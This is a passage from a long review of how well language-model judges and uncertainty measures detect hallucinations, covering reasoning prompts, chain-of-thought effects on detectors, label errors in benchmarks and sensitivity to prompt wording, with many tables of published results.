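| Unanswerable problems | 59.5 (42 / 23) | 59.5 (41 / 22) | 81.5 (76 / 13) |
| Contradictions | 64.0 (31 / 3) | 83.3 (79 / 12) | 87.0 (87 / 13) |

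Planning and reasoning clearly helped the judge on the mathematics problems. It caught far more of the faulty items and raised fewer false alarms. In question answering and dialogue, the judge mostly just became more likely to answer "Yes". It flagged half of the sound dialogue replies, and the overall gain in dialogue is so small that it could be due to chance. For summaries and contradictions, most of the improvement came from the task description alone, without any planning.

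DeepSeek-V3, a stronger model, showed the same pattern. In question answering, these prompts raised its recall from 49% to 74%, but they also raised its false-positive rate from 9% to 33%, so its accuracy was 70.5%, compared with 70.3% for a direct question. On the mathematics problems, its accuracy rose from 68.0% to 89.5%.

The effect of reasoning on false alarms depends partly on how the prompt asks for it. When GPT-3.5-turbo got a simpler step-by-step prompt, its recall in question answering fell from 21% to 13%, so asking for reasoning does not always make a judge flag more outputs.

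*HalluClean* also includes a test that the original HaluEval study lacked, with reasoning and background knowledge in the same prompt. These are GPT-3.5-turbo's results on HaluEval's questions, in the same format:

| Prompt | Without knowledge | With knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 59.3 (21 / 2) | 65.3 (45 / 14) |
| Planning and reasoning | 66.5 (71 / 38) | 82.3 (73 / 9) |

Combining reasoning with knowledge raised accuracy by 23 points, while adding only one of them raised it by 7 or 6. Reasoning without knowledge led to many false alarms, perhaps because it made the judge more likely to doubt answers it couldn't check. With knowledge added, the judge caught about as many hallucinations and wrongly flagged far fewer sound answers. The sample is small, the judge is an old model, and HaluEval's passages are unusually favourable evidence, so the gain would probably be smaller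 elsewhere.

### Guiding models that already reason

Models trained to reason can also benefit from instructions on how to reason. In *CLATTER*, Eliav, Cattan and colleagues (2025) told judge models to split a claim into parts, look in the source for evidence for or against each part, and accept the claim only if the source supported every part. The baseline prompt asked for a verdict without giving a method.

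Across three datasets, the instructions raised accuracy by an average of 3.8 points for four reasoning models and 1.9 for four standard ones. On interview summaries, all four reasoning models improved (QwQ-32B by 9.6 points), while all four standard models got worse. Eliav and colleagues suggest that reasoning models are better at following such detailed procedures. They report only accuracy for these comparisons, so we can't tell whether the instructions changed how readily the judges flagged claims, as *HalluClean*'s prompts did.

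### Reasoning about which words are wrong

Reasoning can make a judge either more or less cautious when it has to mark the unsupported words. Su, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this on RAGTruth in *Learning to Reason for Hallucination Span Detection*. Chain-of-thought made almost no difference to Qwen2.5 7B, whose average F1 was 16.0 without it and 16.2 with it. It made Qwen2.5 14B more cautious on summaries, raising precision from 28.0% to 44.4% and lowering recall from 36.2% to 26.1%. GPT-5, which they tested only with chain-of-thought, marked too much text, with 71.2% recall but only 30.0% precision.

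The researchers also sampled several replies per item and used the human labels to pick the best one. The more replies they sampled, the more chain-of-thought outperformed direct answers. So a judge often finds the right words in one of its attempts, but a user without the labels can't tell which one.

They then trained Qwen2.5 7B by reinforcement learning, rewarding it when the words it marked after reasoning matched the human labels. Its F1 reached 55.9, compared with 50.1 for the same model trained to answer without reasoning and 51.2 for OpenAI's o3 with chain-of-thought. At first, the reward pushed the model towards marking nothing, because an empty reply earns the full reward on a text without hallucinations, while a reply to a hallucinated text earns it only by marking exactly the right words. Halving the weight of the texts without hallucinations in training raised recall from 47.3%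 to 51.2% and lowered precision from 64.9% to 62.9%.

Training on one dataset may not carry over to others. Huang and Lane tested a different detector, fine-tuned on RAGTruth without this kind of reasoning training. It had an F1 of 0.865 on RAGTruth's question-answering task, but only 0.367 on answers to open-ended questions from two other datasets. A prompted GPT-5-mini with reasoning was more consistent, scoring between 0.40 and 0.60 on all six kinds of task.

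## When the text under review was itself written with chain-of-thought

Like the judge in the last section, the generator can reason before it answers, which usually makes its answers more accurate. But the remaining errors may be harder to find, at least for methods that look for signs of the generator's uncertainty. Cheng, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Obscures Hallucination Cues in Large Language Models*, tested eight such methods and found that reasoning weakened most of them, though the size of the effect varied a lot between models and datasets.

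### Detectors that look for uncertainty

All of these methods assume that a model is less certain when it makes something up. The simplest measure is perplexity, which is low when the generator assigned high probabilities to its own words. A reply's perplexity is 2 if every token had a probability of 0.5, and 10 if every token had a probability of 0.1. Cheng and colleagues group perplexity with methods that use the model's internal states.

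Other methods check whether the model gives the same answer every time. *SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) has the generator respond to the same request 20 more times, with some randomness. If the model has learned a fact, the replies should agree on it. One version uses a small classifier trained for natural language inference (NLI) to estimate how strongly each extra reply contradicts a sentence in the original.

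The prompt version gives a language model one extra reply at a time as context and asks whether it supports the sentence. "Yes" counts as 0, "No" as 1 and anything else as 0.5, and the hallucination score is the average across replies. If a model says that Urraca was Afonso II's mother, and the answer is "No" for 14 of the 20 extra replies and "Yes" for the other six, the score is 0.7. This is source-grounded checking with the generator's own other replies as the source. Cheng and colleagues call it a hybrid because it combines consistency with a model's evaluation of the text.

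Manakul and colleagues tested their method on 238 Wikipedia-style passages written by GPT-3, most of them about people. The prompt version's scores correlated at 0.78 with human ratings, compared with 0.74 for the NLI version and at most 0.58 for GPT-3's own token probabilities. When the researchers replaced the extra replies with the opening paragraph of the real Wikipedia article, the correlation rose to 0.86.

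EigenScore, another hybrid, compares the model's internal states across several replies. A higher score means that the replies differ more in meaning (*Logical Consistency as a Bridge*, 2026). The last kind of detector, self-evaluation, prompts the generator to report its confidence.

Any of these methods can fail when a model has learned something false. *Towards Unification of Hallucination Detection and Fact Verification for Large Language Models* (2025) points out that a model may then give the same wrong answer every time, with little uncertainty.

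### Fewer errors, and usually weaker detection

Cheng and colleagues generated text with four models: Llama 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion parameters, Mistral 7B, and an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model trained to reason. The models answered questions from TriviaQA, HaluEval and PopQA, which covers obscure subjects, and summarized CNN and Daily Mail articles.

The researchers either had each model answer directly or gave it one of three reasoning prompts. For zero-shot chain-of-thought, they told it to think step by step. For least-to-most, they asked which subproblems it had to solve first. For minimum reasoning path, they asked for several steps, each doing as much of the work as possible. To get direct answers from the DeepSeek model, they gave it an empty reasoning block.

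Reasoning usually reduced errors. When answers were marked by matching their text to the reference, zero-shot chain-of-thought lowered Llama 8B's error rate from 69.7% to 63.4% on HaluEval's questions and from 20.6% to 18.4% on TriviaQA. DeepSeek's error rate fell from 80.8% to 70.8% on HaluEval and from 38.2% to 36.8% on TriviaQA. But on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, the share of DeepSeek's answers that an automatic grader rated as truthful fell from 56% to 21%.

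The next table shows how well five detectors separated right answers from wrong ones, first for direct answers and then for answers written with zero-shot chain-of-thought. The scores are AUROC percentages, where 50 is chance.

| Generator and questions | Perplexity | EigenScore | SelfCheckGPT, NLI | SelfCheckGPT, prompt | Stated certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, TriviaQA | 75.6 / 69.9 | 70.4 / 67.6 | 82.2 / 77.9 | 77.2 / 69.3 | 64.4 / 59.4 |
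| Mistral 7B, TriviaQA | 64.2 / 66.6 | 60.4 / 67.8 | 73.5 / 68.5 | 84.5 / 76.4 | 59.0 / 58.0 |
| Llama 70B, TriviaQA | 72.3 / 70.4 | 73.4 / 70.4 | 76.1 / 70.9 | 68.2 / 72.8 | 73.3 / 66.6 |
| DeepSeek 8B, TriviaQA | 54.2 / 51.4 | 57.2 / 52.6 | 71.3 / 54.1 | 73.5 / 62.6 | not reported |
| Llama 8B, PopQA | 75.4 / 72.9 | 70.8 / 73.0 | 62.9 / 69.4 | 65.3 / 54.4 | 76.8 / 65.1 |
| Mistral 7B, PopQA | 68.0 / 62.7 | 62.8 / 66.3 | 59.6 / 59.0 | 77.3 / 72.3 | 64.8 / 62.3 |
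| Llama 70B, PopQA | 71.3 / 67.2 | 67.2 / 72.5 | 65.0 / 64.3 | 72.9 / 69.2 | 67.7 / 57.6 |
| DeepSeek 8B, PopQA | 53.0 / 51.0 | 53.9 / 53.7 | 63.3 / 58.7 | 70.7 / 67.5 | not reported |

With HaluEval's questions included, the average loss was 6.1 points for stated certainty, 4.8 for the prompt version of SelfCheckGPT, 3.6 for the NLI version and 2.5 for perplexity. EigenScore gained 0.6.

Across all the reasoning prompts and both ways of marking answers, AUROC fell in 440 (61%) of the 726 comparisons for which Cheng and colleagues published scores, though they give the total as 768. It fell in 42 of 54 comparisons for stated certainty, 68 of 96 for the prompt version of SelfCheckGPT, 56 of 96 for the NLI version and 48 of 96 for EigenScore.

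The researchers conclude that self-evaluation suffers most, which fits their data well. They also conclude that consistency methods are more robust. That fits EigenScore, but in the averages above the NLI version of SelfCheckGPT lost more than perplexity did. A detector can also lose a lot and remain the best. On Mistral's answers to both sets of questions in the table, the prompt version of SelfCheckGPT lost 5 to 8 points and still beat every other detector.

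### Problems with the scores

The second way of marking answers, by similarity in meaning to the reference, gives some odd results. By this measure, zero-shot chain-of-thought raised Llama 8B's accuracy on HaluEval's questions from 39.9% to 77.4%, while least-to-most left it at 38.9%. With text matching, the two prompts have almost the same accuracy, 36.6% and 37.0%. The similarity scores probably depended on how the answers were phrased, so the table above uses text matching. Text matching isn't very reliable either, as the automatic measures correlated with human judgments at only 0.66 to 0.69 in a check of 150 answers.

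The AUROC figures are also strange. Many of the nearly 1,000 are within a point or two of 50, but none is below it. The researchers probably reversed a detector's scores whenever it did worse than chance. Their correlation figures support this. On news summaries, the prompt version of SelfCheckGPT correlates negatively with quality for Llama 8B and positively for Mistral, yet both AUROCs are above 50. With such reversals, a drop from 55 to 45 would look like no change, so the study may understate some losses.

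### Why wrong answers start to look certain

Cheng and colleagues propose that reasoning makes a model more confident in its answer whether or not it is right. They first saw this in multiple-choice tests, where they could read the probability of the chosen option. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, reasoning raised Llama 8B's accuracy from 90.5% to 97.7%. But the probability became less useful for detecting errors (its AUROC fell from 86.0% to 77.4%) because wrong options now got high probabilities too.

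Stated certainty can rise in the same way. Asked a TriviaQA question about Walter Matthau's first film, a model with the least-to-most prompt gave a wrong answer and appealed to "reliable sources such as IMDb and Wikipedia". Its stated certainty rose from 0.2 to 1.0. Repeated sampling still gave a hint of the problem, since the right film, *The Kentuckian*, appeared in 3 of the 15 replies drawn for EigenScore and 1 of the 20 drawn for SelfCheckGPT.

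A fall in AUROC doesn't prove this explanation, though. Reasoning may correct the mistakes a model was unsure about and leave the ones it was sure about. The remaining errors would then be harder to detect even if the model's confidence in each of them hadn't changed.

Better evidence comes from *The Cost of Reasoning* (Welch, Konuk and Smith, 2026), which studies models that answer questions about images. The paper argues that a model's reasoning has usually stated the conclusion before the model writes its final answer. The words of the answer are then easy to predict, so their probability reflects agreement with the reasoning more than the chance that the answer is right.

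To test this, they took 3,900 questions on which the model's reasoning mentioned its final answer. They masked every mention and recalculated the probability of the same answer. They scored this probability on a scale where 1 means that all the wrong answers rank as least certain and 0 means that the ranking is no better than random:

| Condition | Score |
|---|---|
| Direct answers | 0.50 |
| With reasoning | 0.14 |
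| With reasoning, mentions of the answer masked | 0.48 |
| With reasoning, as many random tokens masked | 0.21 |

The answers were identical in the last three conditions, so a different mix of errors can't explain the recovery. The length of the reasoning doesn't explain the extra confidence either, since confidence tended to be lower when the reasoning was longer.

Welch and colleagues also sampled ten answers per question and measured how many agreed with the most common one. Reasoning raised this method's score from 0.35 to 0.68 on mathematics problems with images. But on recognizing pet breeds, where reasoning slightly lowered accuracy, the score fell from 0.53 to 0.26.

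### How many errors get through

A user cares about how many wrong answers go unnoticed, which depends on both the number of errors and how easy they are to detect. For example, if a generator gets 300 of 1,000 questions wrong when it answers directly, and a detector catches 60% of the errors, 120 go undetected. If chain-of-thought cuts the errors to 200 but also makes them harder to detect, 140 go undetected when the detector catches 30% of them, and 110 when it catches 45%.

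Welch and colleagues measured this trade-off as the chance that an answer is both wrong and accepted, averaged over all possible thresholds. They used each answer's probability to decide whether to accept it. On the mathematics problems, reasoning raised accuracy from 63.6% to 70.4% and lowered this risk from 0.143 to 0.126, even though it made errors harder to pick out. On questions about everyday images that require outside knowledge, reasoning lowered accuracy from 55.9% to 52.1% and raised the risk from 0.167 to 0.208. When they used agreement between samples instead of probability, reasoning lowered the risk on the mathematics problems from 0.148 to 0.068.

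A user who has no detector loses nothing from the masking effect, and is better off with reasoning wherever it makes answers more accurate.

### Models trained to reason

The problem also appears with models trained to reason without being asked. In Welch and colleagues' tests, answer probabilities were usually even less useful with such a model than with chain-of-thought prompting.

*Harnessing Reasoning Trajectories for Hallucination Detection via Answer-agreement Representation Shaping* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors on text-only reasoning models. On four sets of questions, stated certainty had an AUROC of 24% to 45% for Qwen3-8B, which means the model tended to report more certainty when it was wrong. SelfCheckGPT scored between 52% and 55%. These tests didn't include answers written without reasoning, so they don't show that reasoning caused the poor results. In a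 separate comparison, the researchers kept the answers fixed and read the model's internal states with and without the reasoning. Including the reasoning had mixed effects and sometimes made detection worse.

To remedy this, they make small random changes to the model's internal state just before it answers and check whether the answer changes. They use the results to train a small add-on that makes unstable answers easier to recognize. On TruthfulQA, this method raised one detector's AUROC from 66.9% to 86.6% without any human labels. It requires access to the model's internals, so users of most commercial models can't apply it.

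The evidence on stated confidence is mixed. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (2025) reports that reasoning models matched their confidence to their accuracy better than other models in 33 of 36 settings. The timing of the estimate may matter. *CALIBER* (2026) notes that confidence stated before thinking is about whether the model can solve the problem, while confidence stated afterwards is about a particular answer.

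The reasoning may also contain useful signs of uncertainty. In *When Thinking Hurts* (2026), another study of models that process images, the uncertainty of the words in the reasoning predicted hallucinations with an AUROC of 0.786. The length of the reasoning did almost as well, at 0.776, while the uncertainty of the final answer did worse than chance.

### Why a separate judge may still benefit from reasoning

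Cheng and colleagues changed only how the generator worked and never compared a judge that reasons with one that doesn't, so their results don't show that a separate judge should avoid reasoning. Most of their detectors also depend on the generator's probabilities, internal states or assessment of its own answer. A separate judge assesses a claim independently and can check it against a document, so the generator's inflated confidence needn't affect it.

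A judge that reasons can become overconfident in its verdict, as Chegini and colleagues found when they allowed very few false alarms. But reasoning can still improve verdicts, as in *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents*, where it helped judges identify the hallucinated words more accurately.

If the text under review includes the generator's reasoning, that reasoning could mislead a separate judge in another way. The judge might trust the wrong answer about Matthau's first film because the text cites IMDb and Wikipedia. Removing the reasoning would avoid this, but it would also hide any mistakes in the steps that could have revealed the error. Cheng and colleagues didn't test which effect matters more.

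## What a plain instruction achieves in 2026, by type of error

A zero-shot judge that isn't asked to reason is the baseline for the other strategies. In a test from October 2026, a general-purpose model prompted this way reached a balanced accuracy of 77% to 83% on five types of error. It did much worse on natural factual errors when it had no source to check against. The scores depend on the wording of the instruction and on the human labels, which are often wrong where a judge disagrees with them.

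### Five types of error, one prompt for each

Liu and colleagues, who compared the judges gpt-6-sol and pplx on answers with source documents, also tested them on four other types of error. The whole test has 9,852 items from six datasets, and some answers are used for two types of error. gpt-6-sol is an OpenAI model that normally writes text. The other five judges, including pplx, are decision models, which return a probability for each permitted verdict instead of writing text.

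For each type of error, all six judges received the same instruction, which defined what to flag and what to pass. For conflicts with context, for example, they were told to flag a claim that the context doesn't support, even if the claim might be true. gpt-6-sol had to give a verdict and its own probability estimates without an explanation. If its prompts were as long as those of gpt-6-luna, a decision model from the same company, its cost implies replies of roughly 100 tokens, so any hidden reasoning must have been brief.

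The last two columns show balanced accuracy in percent:

| Type of error | Example | Items | gpt-6-sol | Best decision model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual contradiction | 19 EU countries use the euro (the annotators' figure is 20) | 1,621 | 81.6 | 78.9 (pplx) |
| Factual fabrication | A list of inventions includes the "chromoflare device", which doesn't exist | 1,616 | 82.1 | 82.7 (gpt-6-luna) |
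| Conflict with context | A summary reports four attackers killed, but the article reports three | 2,675 | 82.7 | 82.7 (pplx) |
| Logical inconsistency | A novel is the result of a promise to a dying man, and later of a bet | 1,646 | 77.1 | 73.3 (pplx) |
| Instruction violation | An answer contains spaces, although the user ruled them out | 2,294 | 78.9 | 71.1 (pplx) |

Many researchers wouldn't call the last two types hallucinations, since an answer can break a formatting rule and still be true. The decision models also fall furthest behind on these two types.

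The study uses only one prompt for each type of error, and no condition adds reasoning, examples or a search. The scores are a useful baseline, but they don't measure how much a different prompt would change the results.

### Planted errors are easier to find

The scores for three of the types combine two datasets each, and the results on those datasets differ a lot. These are gpt-6-sol's results in percent:

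| Type and dataset | Balanced accuracy | Missed | Wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contradiction, FAVABench | 67.3 | 17 | 48 |
| Contradiction, HADTest | 80.4 | 28 | 12 |
| Fabrication, FAVABench | 68.4 | 41 | 22 |
| Fabrication, HADTest | 92.6 | 8 | 7 |
| Logical inconsistency, ContraDoc | 77.7 | 31 | 13 |
| Logical inconsistency, ROSCOE | 65.2 | 63 | 7 |

FAVABench contains errors that ChatGPT and Llama models made on their own. In HADTest, GPT-4o inserted a single error into each faulty response. The judge did far better on the inserted errors, especially fabrications.

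The combined score for factual contradiction, 81.6%, is higher than the score on either dataset. Most of the hallucinated items (224 of 344) come from FAVABench, where gpt-6-sol flagged responses readily, while most of the sound ones (1,124 of 1,277) come from HADTest, where it flagged few. This difference between the datasets raises the combined score, even though it doesn't help the model separate hallucinated responses from sound ones within either dataset. A simple average of the two datasets' scores is about 74%.

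Some contradictions are also much harder to spot than others. ContraDoc made documents contradict themselves by inserting or replacing a sentence. gpt-6-sol caught 93% of the insertions but only 53% of the replacements. It caught 90% of contradictions involving a negation or a number, and 40% of those involving a perspective or an emotion. On ROSCOE, which contains step-by-step reasoning by models, the judge reached 84% on arithmetic problems but only 48% to 61% on the other three kinds of problem.

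### The same score with opposite mistakes

On conflicts with context, gpt-6-sol and pplx tie, but gpt-6-sol raises more false alarms and pplx misses more hallucinations. If 20 of 1,000 answers were hallucinated, gpt-6-sol would catch about 19 of them and raise about 280 false alarms, while pplx would catch about 14 and raise about 31. gpt-6-sol would suit someone who has time to recheck the roughly 300 answers it would flag; otherwise, pplx would be more suitable.

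The tie also depends on which models wrote the answers. The answers come from RAGTruth, which used models from 2023. On answers by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, pplx scored 54%, close to guessing, while gpt-6-sol scored 80%. pplx made up the difference on answers by Llama 2 models (85% against 78%) and Mistral 7B (85% against 81%). The combined score is therefore not a reliable guide for checking the output of a strong generator.

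pplx did worst on small errors. It caught 57% of the answers with one annotated error and 96% of those with three or more. The corresponding figures for gpt-6-sol were 91% and 99%.

Liu and colleagues kept the threshold for a flag at 50%. Moving it to change the balance should be harder with gpt-6-sol, because it was at least 90% confident in 88% of its verdicts, including 69% of its mistaken ones. On average, pplx's confidence separated correct verdicts from mistakes somewhat better, but still only moderately well.

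### Passing doubtful cases to another cheap judge

The decision models are cheap enough to use several on the same item. gpt-6-sol cost about $31 for the whole test and took 2.1 seconds per item, while pplx cost 21 cents and took 0.3 seconds.

The most successful combination was a cascade, in which the best decision model judges every item and passes its lowest-confidence items to the next model. For conflicts with context, pplx passed the 20% of items with its lowest confidence to jev, another decision model. This raised balanced accuracy from 82.7% to 84.6% and cost little more than 1% as much as gpt-6-sol.

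That figure is slightly optimistic because the researchers chose the 20% share using the same items they tested it on. When they chose the shares using four fifths of the items and tested them on the rest, the cascades scored 81.7% on contradictions, 84.4% on fabrications and 84.2% on conflicts with context. All three scores are at least as high as gpt-6-sol's, but the differences could be due to chance. The improvements of 1.6 to 2.8 points over the best single decision model are probably not due to chance.

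On logical inconsistencies, passing items on to another model never helped, because the models tended to make the same mistakes. Pplx alone stayed 3.9 points behind gpt-6-sol on this type. On instruction violations, the cascade was about 7 points behind gpt-6-sol. A majority vote of three decision models did worse than the cascade on every type and cost more on all but one. Liu and colleagues didn't test a cascade that ends with gpt-6-sol.

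### Judging without a source or an answer key

For the two factual types, the prompt contained only the question and the answer, so gpt-6-sol had to rely on memory, which is probably one reason it scored low on FAVABench. Two other studies from autumn 2026 measure more directly how much worse a judge performs without a source to check the text against.

*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) tested a judge on FRANK's news summaries. Its balanced accuracy was 76.9% with the article in the prompt and 56.5% without it. Replacing the article with a known good summary didn't help (55.2%), because the judge then flagged correct sentences.

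In a second test, on 500 pairs, the judge reviewed answers. It scored 64.5% with no help, 85.2% with background knowledge and 91.9% with the correct answer. Part of the last gain is trivial, since a correct answer repeats the reference. According to the study, a reference helps when only one answer is acceptable and does harm when it is one of many acceptable texts. HaluEval's sample-contrast test differed because it didn't label the correct answer.

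Specialist questions are harder still. *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (2026) used questions about perovskite solar cells whose answers are statistics calculated from a collection of data. Without the answer key, Claude Opus rejected 30.7% of the correct answers because it couldn't verify the figures. Two small open-weight judges, Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-8B, made the opposite error, accepting 45.7% and 58.0% of the wrong answers. They judged 48.4% and 62.1% of all the answers correct, when only 20.4% were.

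A user without a reference could look for signs that the generator was uncertain instead. *From Tokens to Semantics* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026) includes a prompt for a judge that sees no reference, but mainly tests uncertainty measures on seven datasets. One well-known measure, semantic entropy, is based on how much the meanings of several sampled answers differ. It is zero, and so gives no warning, when all the answers mean the same thing. This happened for 39% of the hallucinated items in the most favourable dataset, which contains ambiguous questions, and for 99% in a set of financial summaries. Measures that also use token probabilities did better, but no method was best everywhere.

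### Long documents and natural errors

Having the source in the prompt doesn't make the task easy, especially if the source is long. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2026) introduces the TRIVIA+ benchmark for answers based on retrieved documents, which are up to 94,000 characters long. It has 3,224 answers from three models, and 35% of the answers are hallucinated. Up to six annotators labelled each sentence. To find more errors, the researchers chose questions on which one model's answer shared few words with the correct one.

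The judge was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024. Its prompt had no examples but asked for step-by-step thinking, so it is a chain-of-thought prompt, although the study calls it zero-shot. The model caught 82% of the hallucinated answers and wrongly flagged about 29% of the sound ones, a figure calculated from the published scores.

Adding three examples of the judge's earlier mistakes to the prompt barely changed balanced accuracy, which was 76.6% without them and 76.4% with them. The judge flagged slightly more answers, both with and without hallucinations.

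The judge did worse on long documents, with an F1 of about 0.72 for those of 1,000 to 5,000 characters and 0.62 for longer ones. Some of the drop could reflect a different share of hallucinated answers, which Chen and colleagues don't report by length. A fine-tuned Mistral 7B fell further, from 0.70 to 0.50. The same kind of detector, trained on HaluEval's questions, scored 0.996 on them, which is more evidence that HaluEval's false answers are easy to recognize by their style.

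Chen and colleagues also replaced the human labels with verdicts that a model produced using the prompt without examples. Against these labels, the F1 of the judge with examples rose from 0.69 to 0.93. A benchmark labelled by a model can therefore make similar judges look far better than they are.

### How many of the judge's errors are label errors?

Human labels are also unreliable, as the ClearFacts audit found. *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026) looked for wrong labels in two older sets of news summaries, QAGS-C and SummEval. The judges were GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, with thinking mode off or at its minimum. The prompt defined a hallucination as information that the article doesn't support. The judges had to give a reason and then the exact unsupported words, so they did a little reasoning before the verdict.

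GPT-5 Mini agreed with the original labels on 86.0% of the QAGS-C summaries and Gemini on 87.7%. Two of the researchers then reviewed all 41 QAGS-C summaries on which the label and the two judges didn't all agree, and 100 of the 242 such summaries in SummEval. The table shows how often they sided with the judge or judges that disagreed with the label. The counts are calculated from the published percentages.

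| Disagreement | QAGS-C | SummEval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge flagged a summary labelled as sound | 16 of 17 | 56 of 61 |
| Judge passed a summary labelled as hallucinated | 6 of 24 | 22 of 39 |

Nearly all the apparent false alarms were real errors that the original annotators had overlooked, but the apparent misses were more often the models' own mistakes. On QAGS-C, about half of GPT-5 Mini's 33 supposed mistakes were label errors, as were 21 of Gemini's 29. With the new labels, GPT-5 Mini's accuracy rose to 90.2% and Gemini's to 96.2%.

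The corresponding estimates for SummEval can't all be right. According to the study, both judges match the new label on 92.4% of the summaries, but each judge is correct on only about 91%. The counts from the 100 reviewed cases are safer to use.

The review probably favoured the judges. As in the ClearFacts audit, the reviewers saw the judges' reasons, and nobody checked the summaries on which the label and both judges agreed. The reviewers also had no special training in the task, and if they couldn't agree, a majority vote decided the label, and each judge had one vote. A fairer review would hide the judges' verdicts and include a sample of the unchecked summaries.

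In *Beyond Majority Vote* (2026), experts reviewed disagreements between the first annotators and a judge on medical texts, and found that the judge had caught errors the annotators had missed. New judge runs, whose output nobody had reviewed, also caught such errors, but with lower precision than the reviewed judge. The study suggests that some of their apparent false alarms are real errors still missing from the corrected labels. Labels corrected with one judge's help may therefore make the next judge look less precise than it is.

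Some of gpt-6-sol's roughly 500 false alarms on RAGTruth may be correct in the same way. Liu and colleagues used the original labels without reviewing them, so the model's true false-positive rate could be well below the measured 28.8%.

### How much the wording matters

Google's FACTS Grounding leaderboard ranks models by how well their long answers stick to a document of up to 32,000 tokens. Language models judge the answers. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared seven prompts for each of three judge models from 2024, using about 400 answers with human labels. The published rates imply that 62 of those answers were inaccurate.

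The table shows the results for five of the prompts. The first number is the percentage of inaccurate answers the judge missed and the second is the percentage of accurate answers it wrongly flagged.

| Prompt | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| One verdict on the whole answer | 94 / 1 | 73 / 7 | 95 / 4 |
| "Span-level" | 65 / 10 | 21 / 22 | 79 / 10 |
| Sentence by sentence | 53 / 12 | 47 / 31 | 69 / 4 |
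| Sentence by sentence, strict | 32 / 17 | 34 / 35 | 56 / 5 |
| Sentence by sentence, strict, with a double check | 18 / 39 | 26 / 49 | 37 / 21 |

On the same set of answers, GPT-4o missed between 18% and 94% of the inaccurate ones, depending on the prompt. Its macro F1 ranged from 47.0 to 69.7 across all seven prompts.

These prompts differ in more than wording. The prompt that asks for a single verdict ends with "Let's think step-by-step", but GPT-4o still accepted nearly everything. Both published sentence-by-sentence prompts include a solved example and ask for a reason for each label.

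The comparison between those two prompts is the closest thing to a test of wording alone. The strict one instructs the judge to treat a sentence as unsupported unless it can find "straightforward, indisputable evidence" in the document. Its example also includes an extra sentence showing an unsupported claim. With the strict prompt, all three judges caught more of the 62 errors (13 more for GPT-4o and eight more for each of the others) but also raised more false alarms.

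The best prompt depended on the judge and the measure. Jacovi and colleagues chose prompts by macro F1. For Claude, a variant of the span-level prompt scored highest on that measure but missed 45% of the inaccurate answers. The span-level prompt in the table missed 21% and had a higher balanced accuracy (78%, compared with 72% for the variant).

An automatic prompt improver can also make a judge flag more answers as hallucinated. Chen and colleagues ran their prompt with examples through Anthropic's prompt improver and tested the result on RAGTruth's questions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's recall rose from 87.5% to 96.3%, but its false-positive rate rose from about 20% to 36%, so balanced accuracy fell.

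Newer models are also sensitive to the prompt's wording. For the leaderboard's second version, *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) compared the old prompt with a slightly modified one on 320 answers. The modified prompt raised GPT-5's macro F1 only modestly, from 61.8 to 65.2, but changed its behaviour much more. Based on the published precision and recall, GPT-5 caught 46 of the 68 inaccurate answers instead of 19, and wrongly flagged 69 of the 252 accurate ones instead of 18.

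The same modification had the opposite effect on Gemini 2.0 Flash, an older and smaller model. The model caught 7 of the inaccurate answers instead of 23, and its macro F1 fell from 63.4 to 51.3. Cheng and colleagues don't print the modified prompt, so readers can't see which words made one model stricter and the other more lenient.

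## A November 2026 test of thinking, web search and fine-tuning

Few studies have tested several aids to hallucination detection on the same items. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* tested thinking mode, web search and fine-tuning on a new benchmark, HaluCheck. All three improved the judges' results on the benchmark's own texts, and web search generally helped more than thinking. However, one of the two sets of texts has no items free of hallucinations, so it can't show whether judges that reach a verdict more often also raise more false alarms. Another 2026 test of the same five Qwen3 models suggests that they might when they have no evidence to check.

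### Altered facts and invented subjects

HaluCheck has more than 42,000 items in English and Chinese. One part contains records of AI agents using tools. The other contains two sets of texts that the judge has to check against facts about the world, with no source in the prompt.

HALUREAL is about real subjects. The researchers took Wikipedia passages and items from question sets such as HotpotQA and PopQA, and had three open-weight models write false versions by swapping names, dates and other details. Some changes are obvious, such as turning an Israeli music duo formed in 2010 into a Norwegian duo formed in 1985. Others are subtle, such as changing a record's catalogue number from 20-1637 to 20-1638.

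HALUFAKE is about things that don't exist. The models imitated the style of an encyclopedia but made up the content, as in a passage on how the Kingdom of Virell established its lunar ceremonies in 1873.

The researchers labeled each original passage as sound and each altered one as hallucinated, and used a record of the changes to identify the wrong words and their corrections. All three models had to approve an item before it entered the benchmark. People then checked 100 items from each subset and found all the texts and about 98% of the individual alterations valid.

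Moderate changes were the hardest to detect. On average, the judges caught 76.7% of the texts with moderate changes, compared with 81.6% of those with subtle changes and 87.5% of those with obvious ones. Subtle changes may have been easier to catch than moderate ones because some of the subtle items also contain an invented detail, such as a *Variety* article that supposedly explains a song's success.

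Planted errors can differ from natural ones, so the researchers also ran their 14 judges on 400 texts with natural errors. The judges' accuracy on the two kinds of text correlated at 0.95 in English and 0.87 in Chinese. A judge that does well on HaluCheck is therefore likely to do well on natural errors too, but thinking or search may not help as much there.

### Half credit for "uncertain"

The judge has to answer "true", "false" or "uncertain" when asked whether the text contains a hallucination. If it answers "true", it also has to copy out the wrong words and either correct them or leave the correction empty if it classifies the information as made up. On HALUFAKE, only the verdict counts toward the score.

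An "uncertain" verdict earns half a point on both accuracy and recall, so a judge that always answered "uncertain" would score 50%. DeVerna and colleagues, by contrast, let their models answer "Not Enough Information" about political claims but left that label out of the averaged score because it was never the correct rating.

The half point makes the headline scores hard to interpret, so the table splits the verdicts on the English texts into three groups, calculated from the published scores and "uncertain" rates. All figures are percentages. Span F1 measures how accurately the judge identified the incorrect words.

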